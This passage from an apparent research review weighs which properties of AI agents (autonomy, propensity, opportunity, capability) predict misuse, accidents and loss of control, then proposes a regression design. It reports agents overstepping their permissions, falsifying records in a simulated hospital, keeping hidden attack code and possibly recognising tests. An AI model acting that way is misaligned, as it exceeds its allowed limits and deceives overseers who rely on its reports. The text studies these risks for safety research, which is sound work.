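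It is less clear whether the simulations measured loss of control. In one example from Huang and colleagues, an operator instructed the agent to keep a hidden copy of some attack code. Obeying that instruction is closer to misuse. The retraining may have partly taught the model to refuse bad instructions.

### The axes side by side

The following table gives the best evidence for each axis. The last column rates how well that evidence shows that the axis helps predict harm once overall capability is known.

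| Axis | Kind of harm | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in one dangerous field | Misuse | Removing cyberattack material cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score by 9.5 points | Weak: one model, and a test score |
| Generality | Loss of control | Expert judgement only | None |
| Learning efficiency | Misuse | No study of harm | None |
| Task length | Accidents | Longer attempts fail more erratically, even in the same model (Hägele and colleagues) | Weak: shows the form of failure, not its cost |
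| Reliability | Accidents | Reliability has lagged behind accuracy in 15 models (Rabanser and colleagues) | Weak: no link to actual accidents |
| Autonomy | Loss of control | Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that asks first and 27.7% in another (Qu and colleagues) | Moderate: the products differ in other ways |
| Propensity | Misuse and loss of control | Retraining cut harmful outcomes while general ability hardly changed (Huang and colleagues) | Moderate, in simulations |
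| Opportunity | Loss of control | The same models overstepped only when they had a suitable tool (Ying and colleagues) | Strong in simulations, but partly true by definition |

The evidence is much stronger for axes that describe what a system tends to do and what its surroundings let it do than for axes that describe kinds of ability. This is partly because an experimenter can add or remove a permission in minutes, but nobody knows how to make a model more general without changing its other abilities. The lack of evidence for generality is therefore only a weak reason to think it doesn't matter.

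The best predictor also depends on the kind of harm. Propensity and opportunity better predict how often an agent oversteps, while overall capability and skill in the relevant field are still better predictors of the worst harm someone could do by misusing a model, and no experiment has shown otherwise.

### What weakens the evidence

Almost all of these studies measure conduct in tests. An agent that falsifies records in a simulated hospital harms nobody, and it may have recognised the simulation. Even Anthropic's risk scores for real tool calls are estimates, not records of harm. The novice trial came closest to measuring real help, and its results differed sharply from what people had expected from the tests.

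The studies also cover few models. With 12 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.73 or higher. Such a study could easily miss a moderate link between capability and misconduct, so finding "no clear trend" is only weak evidence against one. Several models from one developer also share much of their training, so there are even fewer independent cases.

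Release dates complicate the comparison further. A newer model usually has more ability, newer safety training and more exposure to published safety tests. Any of these could have moved Claude Opus from 1.3% to zero, or GPT from 6.3% to 21.2%. Comparing a model with its predecessor removes differences between developers but leaves all the changes that came with the new release.

The worst outcomes, such as a lasting loss of control, haven't happened, so no score has been tested on how well it predicts them. Researchers have to assume that whatever predicts small unauthorised acts also predicts catastrophes. That assumption could fail in either direction. A careless agent may overstep every week without being able to cause lasting harm, while a very capable one might behave well for years and then cause a catastrophe.

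### A regression that would compare the axes

A better study would follow many models, each in several products, and count harmful incidents of one kind. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the number of incidents when model $i$ runs in product $j$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of tasks it attempts there. A suitable model is

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[Y_{ij}]=\ln n_{ij}+a+f(C_i)+g(t_i)+\sum_k \beta_k A_{k,ij}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected number, $a$ is a constant, $C_i$ is the model's overall capability and $t_i$ is its release date. The functions $f$ and $g$ are curves, so that a nonlinear rise in harm isn't mistaken for the effect of an axis. Each $A_{k,ij}$ is a score on one axis, and $\beta_k$ is its effect with everything else held fixed. If $\beta_k$ were 0.69 for propensity, each extra point would double the expected number of incidents per task.

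The researchers would first fit the equation without the axes and use it to predict incidents for models left out of the fit. They would then add the axes, along with the product of propensity and opportunity, and measure how much the predictions improved. Misuse, accidents and loss of control each need their own equation.

Each model would have to run with both narrow and broad permissions, because if companies gave broad access only to their best models, the equation couldn't separate the effect of opportunity from that of capability. Researchers could assign permissions at random where that is safe. They would also need counts of blocked attempts and of tasks that went well.

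The number of models is the hardest requirement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation $r$ with $k$ other variables held fixed, a study needs roughly

$$N\approx\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3+k$$

models. For a modest correlation of 0.3 and five other variables, that is about 90, six times as many as Rabanser and colleagues tested. Running each model in more products would help with autonomy and opportunity, which vary between products, but much less with generality or learning efficiency, which belong mostly to the model. Researchers could get some of the variation they need by retraining copies of one model to have different propensities, as Huang and colleagues did. Those copies would be good for measuring the effect of propensity, but they would say almost nothing about generality, because they would all have nearly the same abilities.
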